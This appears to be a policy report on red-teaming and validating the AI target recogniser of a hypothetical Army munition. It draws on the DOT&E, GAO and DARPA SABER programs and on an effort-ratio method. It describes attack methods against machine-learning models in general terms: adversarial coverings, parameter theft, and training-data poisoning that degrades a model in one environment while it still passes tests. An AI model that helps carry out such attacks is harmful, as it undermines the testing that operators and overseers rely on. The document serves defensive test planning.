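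Suppose analysts think the enemy's truck-mounted jammer transmits at 400 to 600 watts and can change frequency in under a second, while the Army's surrogate transmits at 500 watts but takes three seconds to do so. The Army's test agency could reasonably accredit the surrogate for flights in which the munition loses its data link altogether. But the agency shouldn't accredit it for testing whether the link can escape jamming by hopping between frequencies, because the surrogate would follow too slowly and make the link look better than it is.

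Without a captured jammer, testers can only validate the surrogate against an intelligence estimate. If the real jammer transmits at 900 watts and the estimate gives a different figure, a surrogate that matches the estimate can still produce misleading test results.

The targets are surrogates too, and they matter more for this munition than for most weapons. If the Army has no foreign tanks to spare, it might add plywood and sheet metal to an American vehicle until the result looks right to a soldier. The recogniser may rely on details that a soldier would ignore, such as the spacing of the wheels or the shadow under the hull. Testers could check this by showing the recogniser pictures of the real tank and the imitation, both without netting and from the same angles. If it recognises 90 percent of the real tanks and 60 percent of the imitations, the testers can't tell how much of a later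 failure is due to the netting and how much to the imitation.

### What TETRA did in fiscal 2025

TETRA contributed intelligence, validation expertise and oversight to 14 joint and service validation efforts that year, including work for the F-35 fighter, the B-21 bomber and ground tests of the Missile Defense System. It also finished 10 radio-frequency threat models, 10 infrared and electro-optical models, and more than 50 closed-loop models, which react to what the system under test does. TETRA maintains a database describing more than 2,000 surrogates, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment.

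An Army tester should find plenty of help there with jammers and tanks. But the validation efforts that DOT&E names mostly concern aircraft, missiles and electronic warfare, and none covers a team that attacks machine-learning models.

The closest existing work is probably TETRA's on electronic warfare that uses AI. TETRA began building models of these threats in fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E, and in 2025 it compiled its research in a compendium for testers and intelligence staff. An ordinary jammer has a fixed set of responses, which engineers can list and compare with the surrogate's. A jammer that learns is harder to copy, since two with identical hardware could behave differently after training on different signals. To validate a surrogate for one, analysts would need to know something about how the enemy trained it, which they might not be able to determine from captured hardware.

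TETRA also runs control boards for radio-frequency and infrared threats, where people from intelligence, testing, industry and universities review new threats and plan the models and countermeasures that testers will need. In fiscal 2025 it was still developing the first versions of two more boards, for space and for AI. DOT&E doesn't say whether the AI board will deal with enemy systems that use AI, attacks on American AI, or both. The munition's testers would benefit mainly from work on attacks against American AI, and they could usefully ask for it while the board's remit is still open.

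The proposed laser attack on the Army's autonomous truck shows how far the established procedure can be extended. The Center for Countermeasures, the test centre that offered to emulate it, would be reproducing a physical effect on the truck's lidar. Engineers can measure a laser's wavelength, power and beam width and compare each with an intelligence estimate. The software's response to the degraded data would be harder to predict, but they can find out by running the test. The attack is only partly counter-AI, since a blinded lidar would be useless to a human driver as well.

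### Missile-defence models without validation

Even for missiles, the procedure works only if the people who build the models and the people who hold the intelligence work together. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) describes a case where they didn't work together enough.

The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) uses computer models of foreign missiles to design and test its interceptors and sensors. It builds them from intelligence documents that describe a particular missile's size, performance and appearance to a sensor. Pentagon policy requires the Defense Intelligence Agency to validate all of these models. But the Government Accountability Office found that the intelligence agencies hadn't been able to do so, partly because MDA gave them limited insight into how it used their assessments. Any flaw or bias in a model could therefore go unnoticed, and an interceptor that performs well against the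 model might fail against the real missile.

The intelligence agencies were late with the assessments. Their officials told GAO they were overextended because foreign missile activity had surged and they were still switching to new products, including VOLT reports. MDA added to the delay by submitting different kinds of request without ranking them all together. The department pointed to steps it was already taking, but GAO thought it needed to do more. TETRA's validation efforts in fiscal 2025 still included gaps in the models for missile-defence ground tests.

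Counter-AI testers start from a worse position. Missile analysts can watch foreign flight tests, and a committee set up in 2010 coordinates their work. A laboratory that shows pictures to a captured camera gives analysts nothing comparable to watch. The munition's red team may also come from a contractor or university that has no regular contact with intelligence analysts, so a misunderstanding like the one at MDA could easily last until the test is over.

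### Copying a laboratory

To imitate the laboratory, the Army has to reproduce a team and its methods. The laboratory's computers and textile printer are ordinary commercial products, and the danger comes from its people's skill in using them. The Army may have no captured equipment to copy, and having some might not help much.

Testers can still check the team against the adversary profile, one part at a time.

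| Part of the profile | What testers can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Whether the team can reproduce attacks that foreign researchers have published | Unpublished methods, and how inventive the enemy's people are |
| Tools | Whether its computers, printers and practice tanks match the profile | Whether the laboratory has something better |
| Access | A log of every munition, document and query the team received | Whether the enemy has stolen more |
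| Sequence of steps | Whether the team worked its way from a captured munition to a usable covering | Which route the laboratory would choose, and when it would give up |

Before giving its red team access to the munition, the Army could set a demanding skills test, such as reproducing the whole-vehicle pattern that Wang Donghua and colleagues published in 2022. A team that failed would be a poor stand-in for a state laboratory, but passing would show only that the team had reached the level that Chinese researchers were willing to publish several years ago.

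The sequence of steps is easy to get wrong without noticing. In the profile, the laboratory has only three captured munitions. If the red team receives a software copy of the recogniser for convenience, it can run a million pictures overnight. The laboratory would have to test pictures through a real camera, perhaps a few thousand a day, and might damage one of its three munitions. Both teams have what the taxonomies call black-box access, but the red team has a much easier job.

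The last column of the table lists most of what makes one research team better than another. Two groups with the same qualifications and computers can spend a month on a problem and get very different results because one of them happened to try a good idea in the first week. Jammers of the same design vary much less. A certifier can therefore honestly vouch for a red team's resources and procedure, but can't guarantee that the team will find what the enemy would find.

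Whether the Army's engineers think like the enemy's matters less if the red team succeeds. Suppose it designs a covering that hides most tanks, and the log shows that it used no more time, equipment or information than the profile allows. An enemy with the same means could do it too. If the red team fails, however, the validation file can't show whether a different team would also have failed.

Better evidence may arrive after the munition enters service. If soldiers bring back a piece of real enemy netting, testers can fly against it and compare the result with the one for the red team's best covering, so they should keep the red team's samples and records. The comparison would come too late for the decision to buy the munition, but it would show how far to trust the same team's work on the next one.

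### Threat Counter Artificial Intelligence

The Army has spent money on building such a team. Congress added $12.5 million for "threat counter artificial intelligence" to the Army's fiscal 2023 budget for threat simulators, according to *Threat Simulator Development*, an entry in Citizens Against Government Waste's list of earmarks. A summary with the same title from HigherGov, a company that tracks federal spending, lists the work among several congressional additions to the program, alongside imitation drone swarms.

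The ability to do this seems to have taken longer to appear than the money. In AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, then at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, said that the Army's Threat Systems Management Office, which supplies red teams and imitation enemy equipment, had never red-teamed "from a counter-AI perspective". He thought the necessary capabilities might take another couple of years, partly because the Army had to train test engineers and give them easy-to-use tools. His institute was already developing one such tool, called PROTECT, which runs simulated attacks on a machine-learning model and reports the weaknesses it finds. He also gave the example of an enemy who shoots down a drone and reverse-engineers the model on board, which is almost exactly the munition's problem.

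For fiscal 2025 the Army asked for money under a different budget line, which covers cyber weaknesses in its weapons. HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes plans to develop Threat Counter Artificial Intelligence so that red teams could test new military AI against realistic threats. The whole line rose from $6.0 million to $10.1 million that year, partly to pay for the Army's Acquisition Red Team.

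The next request removed the red team's funding from the line, which fell back to $6.4 million. HigherGov attributes this to a shift in emphasis from new red-team assessments to fixing weaknesses that earlier ones had found. But the fiscal 2025 request had already forecast $6.4 million for 2026, so the Army may have planned the increase for one year only.

The 2026 summary doesn't name Threat Counter Artificial Intelligence, and the work could have continued with money from elsewhere. But a red team that depends on congressional additions and a one-year funding increase will struggle to keep its specialists, who are most of what the Army is trying to build.

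### DARPA's SABER program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, runs the largest public effort to build a counter-AI red team. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited proposals in March 2025. Bastian now manages the program and, according to DARPA, says nobody has a well-developed way to assess AI-enabled weapons already in service for these weaknesses.

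SABER's companies and researchers develop attacks using printed objects, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. A government red team then uses the toolkit against real systems that other developers supply. In the first exercise, the team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strike. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments, the first of which uses only existing tools to give a baseline.

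The attacks have to work through the AI. The team may hack into a vehicle to change its model's parameters, but it may not take over the steering directly. DARPA calls the full sequence from gaining access to causing the failure an "AI kill chain". In one of its examples, an attacker breaks into a store of training data and alters the data so that the model performs badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. An ordinary operational test of the munition would probably miss an attack like that.

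DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The three θs are weights. A higher score is better for the red team, and DARPA wants the score to rise 40 percent above the baseline by the ninth month.

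Suppose a red team halves the invented munition's success rate, so P is 0.5. With T at 0.6, C at 0.7 and equal weights of one third, ARTE is about 1.67. If the team then finds a quicker and cheaper way to do the same damage, and T falls to 0.3 and C to 0.45, the score rises 44 percent to 2.4, although the munition performs no worse than before. This is a sensible way to score a red team imitating a tank crew that has only a day and some tarpaulins. A patient state would care much less about time and cost. With all the weight on performance, the score would be 2 both times.

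DARPA can change the weights between exercises, so the formula could suit either enemy. But it measures the red team's effectiveness, not how closely the team resembles any adversary. The public solicitation defines a red team as one that emulates a potential adversary but doesn't call for the methods of any particular country. SABER may therefore produce a very capable team that still needs an adversary profile before it can do threat emulation.

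The experiments on access could help the munition's testers sooner. Under the solicitation, the red team would get no passwords, parameters or ready-made back doors in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answered bidders' questions a few weeks later, describes experiments with several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model down to "hidden-box", which apparently means even less access than black-box. If the same team attacks the same vehicle at each level, the results should show roughly how much a stolen model helps an attacker. The Army could then make a better guess at the gap between its own two tiers.

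Most of this work is still to come. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract on May 4. The plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise, so the baseline experiment may have taken place between June and September 2026, depending on when DARPA started the schedule. No results had appeared publicly by early December. The vehicle exercise would then run until some time in the first half of 2027, and the drone exercise would follow.

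### What classification keeps from the red team

SABER also shows how secrecy separates the people who invent attacks from the people who know what the enemy is doing. Participants in its exercises need a SECRET clearance or higher. Foreign researchers at American universities can contribute only to the unclassified work, and only if they count as US persons, such as permanent residents. Nobody on the program can publish without DARPA's approval, which may put off academics whose careers depend on publishing.

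SABER also excludes techniques classified above SECRET, although DARPA lets bidders mention their experience with them. If the best information about the invented laboratory came from someone who works there, the report would almost certainly be classified above SECRET to protect the source. A red team working under SABER's rules then couldn't use the method the report describes unless the team thought of it independently or found it in a journal.

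Testing outdoors creates another problem, because foreign satellites can photograph a range. If the Army flew the munition against an exact copy of the enemy's newest netting, the enemy might conclude that the Americans had obtained a sample. TETRA has encountered this problem in space. DOT&E reports that TETRA is leading work on a model of one important threat to satellites that testers can't fully try out in a live environment, for reasons of security, safety and policy.

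Testers could hang the secret netting in a closed hangar, photograph it with the munition's camera and insert the pictures into simulated flights. This would protect the secret, but the pictures wouldn't show how the netting looks when it is wet, sagging or caught on a branch.

Intelligence agencies can also write a less classified version of a finding that leaves out how they learned it. A top-secret report might describe how the laboratory makes a tank look like a lorry to a thermal camera. The red team's version could contain only a request to include coverings that make one type of vehicle look like another in infrared. The team could build a covering from that, but it couldn't judge how reliable the finding was or copy the details that make the real covering work. An analyst with full access could help by reviewing the team's plan and pointing out steps that looked unrealistic, as far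 as the rules allowed.

Secrecy can also limit how useful the results are. If the red team beats the recogniser with a classified method, the contractor's engineers may lack the clearance to find out why, so they would know that something needed fixing but not what it was.

### When academic attacks stand in for the enemy's

A red team that can't get the enemy's methods still needs attacks to run. Published research offers hundreds, many with free code, and nobody needs a clearance to use them. Academic attacks can easily end up standing in for the enemy's in a test without anyone having decided that they should.

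DARPA warns that these attacks may be a misleading guide to what would work in military use. Researchers have mostly tested them in controlled settings, with perfect control of the input and unrestricted access to the model. On a battlefield, the light changes, the camera and target both move, and a printed pattern doesn't reproduce the designer's colours exactly. DARPA treats the published results as an upper bound on how well such attacks could work, and considers it an open question whether they would come close to that in practice. DARPA's *SABER* program page says that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings.

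The upper bound applies only to attacks researchers have tried. An enemy could do better with an unpublished method or sheet metal, so a test that relies on academic attacks can overstate the danger from printed patterns and understate the danger from everything else.

The contractor can download the same code. If its engineers know which published patterns the red team is likely to use, they can add pictures of those patterns to the training data, and the recogniser will learn to identify targets despite them. It may then pass the test but fail against a state laboratory's pattern that works on a slightly different principle. The red team should therefore keep at least some of its attacks private, as testers already do with the independent test pictures.

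Suppose the red team has six weeks and no intelligence about the laboratory's own techniques, so it uses a well-known method for designing patches, taken from a conference paper. The test plan reasonably calls this an "advanced adversarial attack", and the final report says that the recogniser withstood advanced attacks. A year later, a general reads this as evidence that it can withstand China's attacks, although nobody has lied and the team tested only the published method.

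The testers can prevent this by recording the source of each attack. For the munition, the record might show that of twelve coverings, one came from an intelligence report, three from photographs taken in Ukraine, six from published research and two from the red team's own ideas. The general could then see that half the coverings came from academics and only one from an intelligence assessment of the enemy.

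## Measuring the gap between the red team's effort and a state's

Even a red team that closely resembles the enemy's laboratory will have far less time. The invented munition's test schedule might give four testers three weeks to attack the recogniser, while a state could have dozens of people working on it for years. If the recogniser withstands the three-week test, the Army has to decide how strongly that result suggests it would withstand years of attack.

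### An account of effort

The test team can start by listing each side's resources under the same headings. The list below covers the first tier of the munition's test, in which the red team imitates the laboratory with captured munitions. All its figures are assumptions.

| Entry | Red team | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 40 |
| Calendar time | 3 weeks | 3 years of 50 working weeks |
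| Skill | Two machine-learning engineers, an optics engineer and a camouflage sergeant | Specialists in the same fields, of unknown quality |
| Computing | 8 graphics processors for 3 weeks | 200 graphics processors for 3 years |
| Access to the model | A software copy that the team can query but not open | The cameras of captured munitions |
| Access to the weapon | Working munitions, a test range and the contractor's engineers | Three captured munitions and no help |
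| Number of attempts | 15 million pictures and 2 full-size coverings | 2.25 million pictures and 300 full-size coverings |
| Choice of moment | Dates that the range sets months ahead | Any day of the war |

In the adversary profile, the laboratory had only 50 weeks. Three years is a better assumption for judging the test's result, because the Army will probably keep the munition for a decade or more and the laboratory has no reason to stop after one year. Retraining the recogniser would probably undo only some of the laboratory's work.

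The picture counts assume that the red team tests a million pictures a night for 15 nights on its software copy, and that the laboratory tests 3,000 a day on its real camera. The laboratory is faster at testing full-size coverings. It has a dozen tanks to practise on and can try two coverings a week, while the red team needs more than a week to print, fit and fly each one.

The choice of when to use the covering is easy to overlook because it adds no hours of work. The red team has to fly on the days it booked, whatever the weather, but the laboratory's army can wait for dusk or snow if its covering works best then. The army can also keep the covering in storage until the first morning of an offensive, so that American engineers have no time to photograph it and retrain the recogniser.

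### How much time red teams get

The best official evidence on the red team's effort comes from cyber testing. DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program pays for red teams to attack the networks of military commands during exercises, and DOT&E reports on the work every year.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, in its fiscal 2022 report, describes a "large gap" between what advanced attackers can do and what the Pentagon's red teams can imitate. It attributes the gap to limited tools, weak tactics, unrealistic rules of engagement, a lack of planning for whole campaigns, and too little time on the network, since exercises and tests typically last one to two weeks. The three weeks in the munition's account are slightly longer than is typical.

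The teams have also been losing their best people. In 2022 DOT&E blamed private companies, which were offering high salaries and remote work. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported that the teams had lost many of their "journeyman and master-level operators" over several years. DOT&E expected the recovery to take many years and a lot more money.

Later reports show little improvement. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* repeats the warning about lost operators and adds that the teams often lack the tools, time and other resources of the adversaries they imitate. Demand almost doubled that year for a reserve of expert operators drawn from laboratories, universities, industry and other red teams. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report again asks for better-resourced red teams. The program supported 49 assessments in 2022 and more than 70 in 2025, so unless the teams grew,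 each assessment probably got less of their attention.

DOT&E has some incentive to report a shortage, because it wants more money for red teams. But it has made much the same complaint in four consecutive reports, and the departures are a specific cause of the shortage. The bigger problem for a tester is that the reports don't give headcounts, so nobody can use them to calculate how many person-weeks a typical weapon gets.

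Counter-AI teams are probably further behind. In 2022 DOT&E's program set up a working group to identify the tools that red teams would need to attack machine-learning systems. In fiscal 2025 the program was still holding meetings on the state of those tools, though it also joined an event at a Navy warfare centre in Indiana that pitted offensive AI tools against defensive ones. DOT&E lists one AI assessment among that year's special projects, down from two the year before. The munition's four testers might therefore spend part of their three weeks learning how to attack a machine-learning system.

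### What small teams found between 2012 and 2017

Short tests can still find many weaknesses. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (October 2018) reviewed cyber tests of weapons under development from 2012 to 2017. Nearly every major program that had gone through operational testing had weaknesses that an enemy could use to disrupt its mission.

In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and controlled all of it within a day, which is less than half a person-week of work. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. One red team guessed a key password in nine seconds, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2018), and several weapons ran publicly available software with the default passwords unchanged.

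The gap in effort hardly matters when a red team succeeds quickly. If two people can take over a weapon in a day, a foreign intelligence service can too, and the program office knows what to fix. The same would be true if an ordinary tarpaulin hid a tank from a munition on the first morning of testing.

The gap matters because a state may find weaknesses that the red teams missed. GAO concluded that the Pentagon didn't know the full scale of the problem, partly because the tests were "limited in scope and sophistication." The teams used only basic to moderately advanced tools. A team that gets in with a default password has little reason to keep trying harder methods, so its report will tend to list the easiest weaknesses. The program office could then fix those and declare the weapon secure while the harder ones remain.

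Safety limits can also hide weaknesses. Nextgov's *GAO* (2018) describes a government team that had to stop a test for fear of damaging the system, although it was using a basic technique that most attackers would try. As a result, nobody learned what the team would have found next. An enemy would have continued, because it would have considered the damage a success.

DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report still lists safety restrictions and networks closed to cyber testing among the limitations in weapon tests. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations that year, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, though many of the reasons for the lower ratings were unrelated to cyber.

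GAO's findings are old, and defences have improved since. DOT&E reported in both 2024 and 2025 that red teams were finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. Stronger defences make short tests harder to interpret. At two or more commands in 2022, red teams couldn't break in or move around even after receiving some access to the network. DOT&E credits the commands with hardening their networks, and it may well be right. But a team that fails after two weeks may have run out of time, and DOT&E thinks a persistent adversary is highly likely to get through any perimeter eventually.

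A short test was enough when most weapons failed it, because a failure is informative however little effort testers needed to cause it. As more weapons pass, testers have to report how much effort they made.

### How much effort a state could make

Official attempts to describe the attacker's side go back at least to 2013, when the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, sorted cyber attackers into six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*.

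- **Tiers I and II** mainly exploit weaknesses that are already known.
- **Tiers III and IV** have more money and expertise, and can discover new weaknesses.
- **Tiers V and VI** can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in systems that are otherwise well protected, for example by tampering with a product before the customer receives it. At the very top are states that can combine cyber attacks with their military and intelligence services.

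The board was writing about computer networks, before machine learning was common in weapons, but its tiers apply fairly well to AI-enabled ones. A tank crew that copies a pattern from a published paper exploits a known weakness. The laboratory with captured munitions looks for undiscovered ones. An intelligence service that plants doctored pictures in the contractor's training data creates a weakness.

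The board also expected top-tier attackers to try simpler methods first and save their best for when they needed them, so it would be a mistake to assume that a capable enemy uses only advanced methods. A state with a laboratory will also use tarpaulins against the munition.

But the tiers don't help estimate how much effort a state would put into attacking one weapon. A great power might spend billions of dollars on cyber attacks overall, and the share for one American munition could be a few million or nothing. The tiers also rank attackers by what they can do, which is weak evidence of how many people they would assign to a particular weapon.

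For a rough sense of scale, the US Department of Defense has about 61,000 military and civilian staff for cyberspace operations, plus more than 9,500 contractors, in almost 440 organisations, according to a September 2025 review by GAO. These people run, defend and attack networks. Forty specialists would be less than a tenth of one percent of that workforce. A state with anything like those resources could easily staff the invented laboratory, but that doesn't show that any state has one.

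### Calculating the effort ratio

The effort ratio is the adversary's assumed person-weeks divided by the red team's. In the example, the red team's four testers working for three weeks make 12 person-weeks. The adversary's 40 specialists working for three years of 50 weeks make 6,000. The ratio is 6,000 divided by 12, or 500.

The figure of 12 is close to certain, because the Army will know how many testers it sent and for how long. The 6,000 is a guess, so the table shows how the ratio changes if the laboratory is smaller or larger.

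| People in the laboratory | Person-weeks over three years | Effort ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 125 |
| 40 | 6,000 | 500 |
| 200 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

The length of the campaign is uncertain too. Ten people working for one year would give a ratio of about 42, and 200 people working for five years would give about 4,200. Public evidence can't rule out either guess.

These ratios are useful to a program manager despite their uncertainty, partly because even the lowest is high. If the enemy has ten people working for a year, the red team has done about 2.4 percent as much work. The Army can therefore tell that the test covered a small part of what a determined state could do, even without knowing the size of the laboratory.

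The ratio can also be used to estimate how much more testing the Army would need to narrow the gap. Doubling the red team to eight people would halve the ratio to 250. Reducing it to 10 against the laboratory of 40 would take 600 person-weeks, or 12 testers working for a full year. That is a lot for a team that can't hire enough people, but it would cost little compared with the $200 million the Army is spending to develop the hypothetical munition.

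The testers should calculate the ratio again after the test, using the time they actually spent attacking the recogniser. If each of the four spends a week setting up equipment and waiting for security passes, only eight person-weeks remain, and the ratio rises to 750.

### What the red team gets for free

The ratio treats a week of the red team's work as equal to a week of the laboratory's. In some ways this underestimates what the red team can do in a week, because the Army can give its testers things that the laboratory would have to work to get.

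The red team can read in the documents what kind of model the recogniser uses and how the camera adjusts to poor light, while the laboratory might need months of experiments to work out the same things. The red team can also question the contractor's engineers. If a test bench gives strange results, a tester can phone the person who designed the camera and learn in ten minutes that it needs a firmware setting, a problem that might take the laboratory a month to solve.

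Direct access to the model saves even more time. The red team has a software copy of the model on the first day, but the laboratory must wait for soldiers to recover unexploded munitions, make them safe and get their cameras working on a bench. For network testing, DOT&E recommends routinely giving red teams immediate access to the target system so that they don't use up scarce resources breaking in.

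The red team also doesn't need to hide, but this is less of an advantage than in a network attack, because the enemy's laboratory can work on a captured camera unobserved too. The enemy needs secrecy later, when its army has to store and move the coverings out of sight of satellites.

Finally, the red team doesn't have to make its attack work in combat. Its sergeant can spend a morning fitting one covering to one parked tank, while the enemy has to manufacture hundreds, deliver them, and teach tired crews to fit them in the dark. The laboratory's 6,000 person-weeks don't include this work. Even a covering that does well on the range could fail in combat because crews tear it on trees or leave it in the depot.

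The testers can roughly value the help by estimating how many person-weeks the laboratory would need to get the same things. If they estimate 600, the laboratory has 5,400 person-weeks left for finding an attack, and the ratio falls only from 500 to 450. A sceptic might give a much higher estimate, arguing that a state spends most of its time obtaining and understanding a weapon. If that took 90 percent of the laboratory's effort, 600 person-weeks would remain and the ratio would be 50.

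For this munition, 90 percent seems too high. Once the laboratory has a working camera, most of the remaining work is designing coverings, printing them and trying them on tanks, and the red team has to do all of that too. For a weapon whose model is hard to access, such as one that runs only on a guarded server, the sceptic could easily be right.

The second tier of the test needs a separate effort ratio. In that tier the red team has the recogniser's parameters, but the enemy it imitates has stolen them too, so access to the model no longer favours the red team. The ratio therefore depends mainly on people and time, and it will be worse than in the first tier if the red team has only a week left for the second.

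### Why one number isn't enough

The ratio of the laboratory's effort to the red team's varies widely across the entries in the account. The laboratory has 1,250 times as much computing as the red team and tries 150 times as many full-size coverings, but the red team shows the recogniser almost seven times as many pictures as the laboratory does. A tester who reported only the number of pictures could make the test look more thorough than the enemy's whole program.

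The number of pictures is also a less useful measure than it seems, because the laboratory can use its 2.25 million answers to train its own copy of the recogniser, then query the copy as often as it likes. The number of full-size coverings may be the best figure to compare, since a covering has to work on a real tank outdoors, and each trial uses up cloth, daylight and flying time.

The same number of person-weeks can produce different results depending on how long the work lasts. Forty people working for three weeks and one person working for 120 weeks both add up to 120 person-weeks, but only the person working alone will see how the covering looks in winter. The larger team can try more ideas at once, but it may not have time to learn from a failed covering before it has to print the next.

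Skill makes an even bigger difference. One experienced attacker may find in an afternoon what four beginners would miss in three weeks. The operator losses DOT&E reports are therefore worse than a headcount would suggest, because a team could replace everyone who left and still get much less done each week. The forty names on an enemy laboratory's staff list might include managers, technicians and people who spend half their time on other projects.

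An engineer who has AI agents write and run attacks overnight can get through far more work in a week than one who does everything by hand, so the number of people will become a less reliable measure of the amount of work. The account should therefore record whether each side is likely to use agents and how much computing power it would have. Agents still can't speed up physical steps such as printing textiles or waiting for the right weather.

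An effort ratio of 500 doesn't make the laboratory 500 times as likely to succeed, because the easiest weaknesses usually turn up early, as they did for the two people who took over a weapon in a day. The laboratory might find nothing in its last thousand person-weeks, or it might find the one covering that works. Turning the ratio into a probability requires further assumptions about how quickly the rate of new discoveries slows.

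### What the ratio is good for

The ratio is most useful for keeping readers from mistaking a short test for a long one. A general who reads that the recogniser withstood advanced attacks would probably interpret the result differently if the same sentence included the 12 person-weeks spent on those attacks and the 6,000 the enemy might spend.

The effort ratio also helps to compare weapons. For example, the Army might be choosing between two munitions that both withstood their red teams, one after 12 person-weeks of attack and the other after 60. The effort ratios are 500 and 100 if the enemy laboratory has 40 people, or 2,500 and 500 if it has 200. In both cases the second munition withstood five times as much effort, so the Army can compare the two without knowing the size of the laboratory. It does need to know that the two red teams had similar skills and access, which is why the rest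 of the account has to accompany the ratio.

Such comparisons depend on good records, which red teams have often kept by hand. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E introduced a tool that automatically logs cyber operators' actions, and estimated that it halved the work of charting them. A similar log for the munition could record each query, covering and flight, and the hours each tester spent on them.

The Army's test agency should keep its own copy of each munition's record. When a support contract stopped during the recent cuts at DOT&E, the office's access to test data suffered for about two months, according to GAO (2026). Anyone comparing the new munition with an older one then might not have been able to get the older one's record.

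## Narrowing the gap before extrapolating

The Army can't give the munition's red team the 6,000 person-weeks that an enemy laboratory might spend. But it can give the team access that an enemy would have to steal, let the team work longer, automate part of the work, and test again once soldiers have the munition. All of these take resources, and even together they wouldn't cover the whole threat.

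### Granting access with white cards

A white card declares that something has happened, so that the test can go on as if it had. On the first morning of the second tier, the test director might give the red team a card that reads "You have stolen the recogniser's parameters", and the contractor would give the team those parameters. The team would start with access that a foreign intelligence service might need two years of hacking and bribery to gain.

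The effort ratio would stay at 500, because the 6,000 person-weeks include only the laboratory's work, not the spies'. But the red team would get more done in its 12 person-weeks, since it could use all of them to design coverings.

A card can also stand in for damage. Range safety staff wouldn't let a live munition dive on an American lorry, but the director can make the soldiers' tablet show the recogniser choosing one and see whether they stop it in time. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E developed similar tools for aircraft, which safely reproduce the effects of an attack on identification transponders while the aircraft fly in exercises.

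Cards are easy to misuse, so the munition's test plan should set conditions for their use. It should list the cards before the test, with a reason for each and the day on which the director may play it. Where the rules allow, the red team should first spend a fixed time trying to gain the access itself. If it gets in after two days, the Army learns that the access can be gained that quickly, which it wouldn't have learned if the director had played the card at the start. Each card should give the team only what the theft would have given the enemy. For example, a card that stands in for stolen parameters shouldn't let the team consult the engineer who trained the model. The plan should also forbid cards that protect the weapon, such as one declaring its encryption unbreakable.

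The direct cost is small. The contractor may charge for the parameters, and someone has to guard the copy, since the red team's laptop gives spies another place to steal the recogniser from.

However, a card is not evidence that the enemy could get the access, so the test report has to estimate that chance separately. Suppose analysts estimate that, within three years, the laboratory has a 25 percent chance of reading the parameters from a recovered munition's memory, a 15 percent chance of getting them by theft from the contractor, and a 5 percent chance of getting them from a leak through a foreign customer. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.75 × 0.85 × 0.95), or about 39 percent.

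In the earlier example, the munition recognised only 35 percent of covered tanks once the red team had the parameters. A general could now read in the report that there is roughly a 40 percent chance of facing that recognition rate within three years, if the laboratory uses the parameters as well as the red team did. That estimate is uncertain: if the chance of reading the memory could be anything from 5 to 50 percent, the total ranges from 23 to 60 percent. The hardware team trying to break the encryption can probably do more than anyone else to narrow the range.

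When an attack needs several steps to succeed, their chances multiply. For doctored footage to work, the contractor has to download it, its labellers have to keep it, and the next training run has to include it. If each step has an even chance and the steps are independent, all three happen about one time in eight. The true figure may be higher, because a contractor who is careless about downloads is probably careless about labels too.

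The red team still does not test the theft itself or the contractor's chance of noticing it. Its results would be the same whether the contractor noticed within a week, which would let the Army start retraining at once, or never noticed, which might leave the enemy with the parameters for years.

### Lengthening the campaign

Access doesn't help much with an attack that takes months to develop. DOT&E came to this view about network red teams a decade ago. It reported that in fiscal 2015 the leaders of US Pacific Command approved a red team to work against the command year-round, partly to make better use of scarce testers. In *Cybersecurity*, DOT&E later judged such teams far better at imitating persistent, state-backed attackers.

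The work became known as Persistent Cyber Operations. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* describes how the Army's Threat Systems Management Office ran it for six combatant commands (the headquarters that direct American forces) in fiscal 2020, and continued remotely through the pandemic. According to Bastian, this same office had never red-teamed from a counter-AI perspective. The Army has therefore had people experienced in long campaigns in the office where it most needs counter-AI skills.

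A red team with one or two weeks has to hurry. With months, it can look around quietly and find weaknesses and ways in that it would otherwise miss. It can then gain privileges step by step, move to other parts of the network, and cause damage at a time it chooses.

The fullest public description of Persistent Cyber Operations covers a mission in fiscal 2023 that lasted about six months and supported two exercises, one at Indo-Pacific Command and one at Transportation Command. Three red teams worked in several theatres. The commands set the teams' objectives, and DOT&E based specific targets on real intelligence. In Persistent Cyber Operations, the long-running teams hand the access they gain to the red teams that play the enemy in an exercise. The exercise teams therefore start inside the network, as they would with a white card, but their colleagues have already shown that an attacker could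 get there.

DOT&E supported seven commands in this way that year and planned to offer the service annually to all of them. It was also preparing to brief Congress on a similar operation against the Missile Defense Agency's networks, which would bring the method closer to weapon programs. DOT&E doesn't give the size of the teams. If each had five people working full time, the six-month mission took about 390 person-weeks, more than thirty times the effort allotted to the munition, though the teams had many networks to cover.

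For the munition, four testers working for 26 weeks would put in 104 person-weeks and cut the effort ratio from 500 to about 58. The ratio would be about 14 if the enemy's laboratory had 10 people and about 288 if it had 200. The team could also print and fly about 17 coverings instead of two, so it could learn from its failures. If the work ran from January to June, the testers would see the coverings against both snow and leaves.

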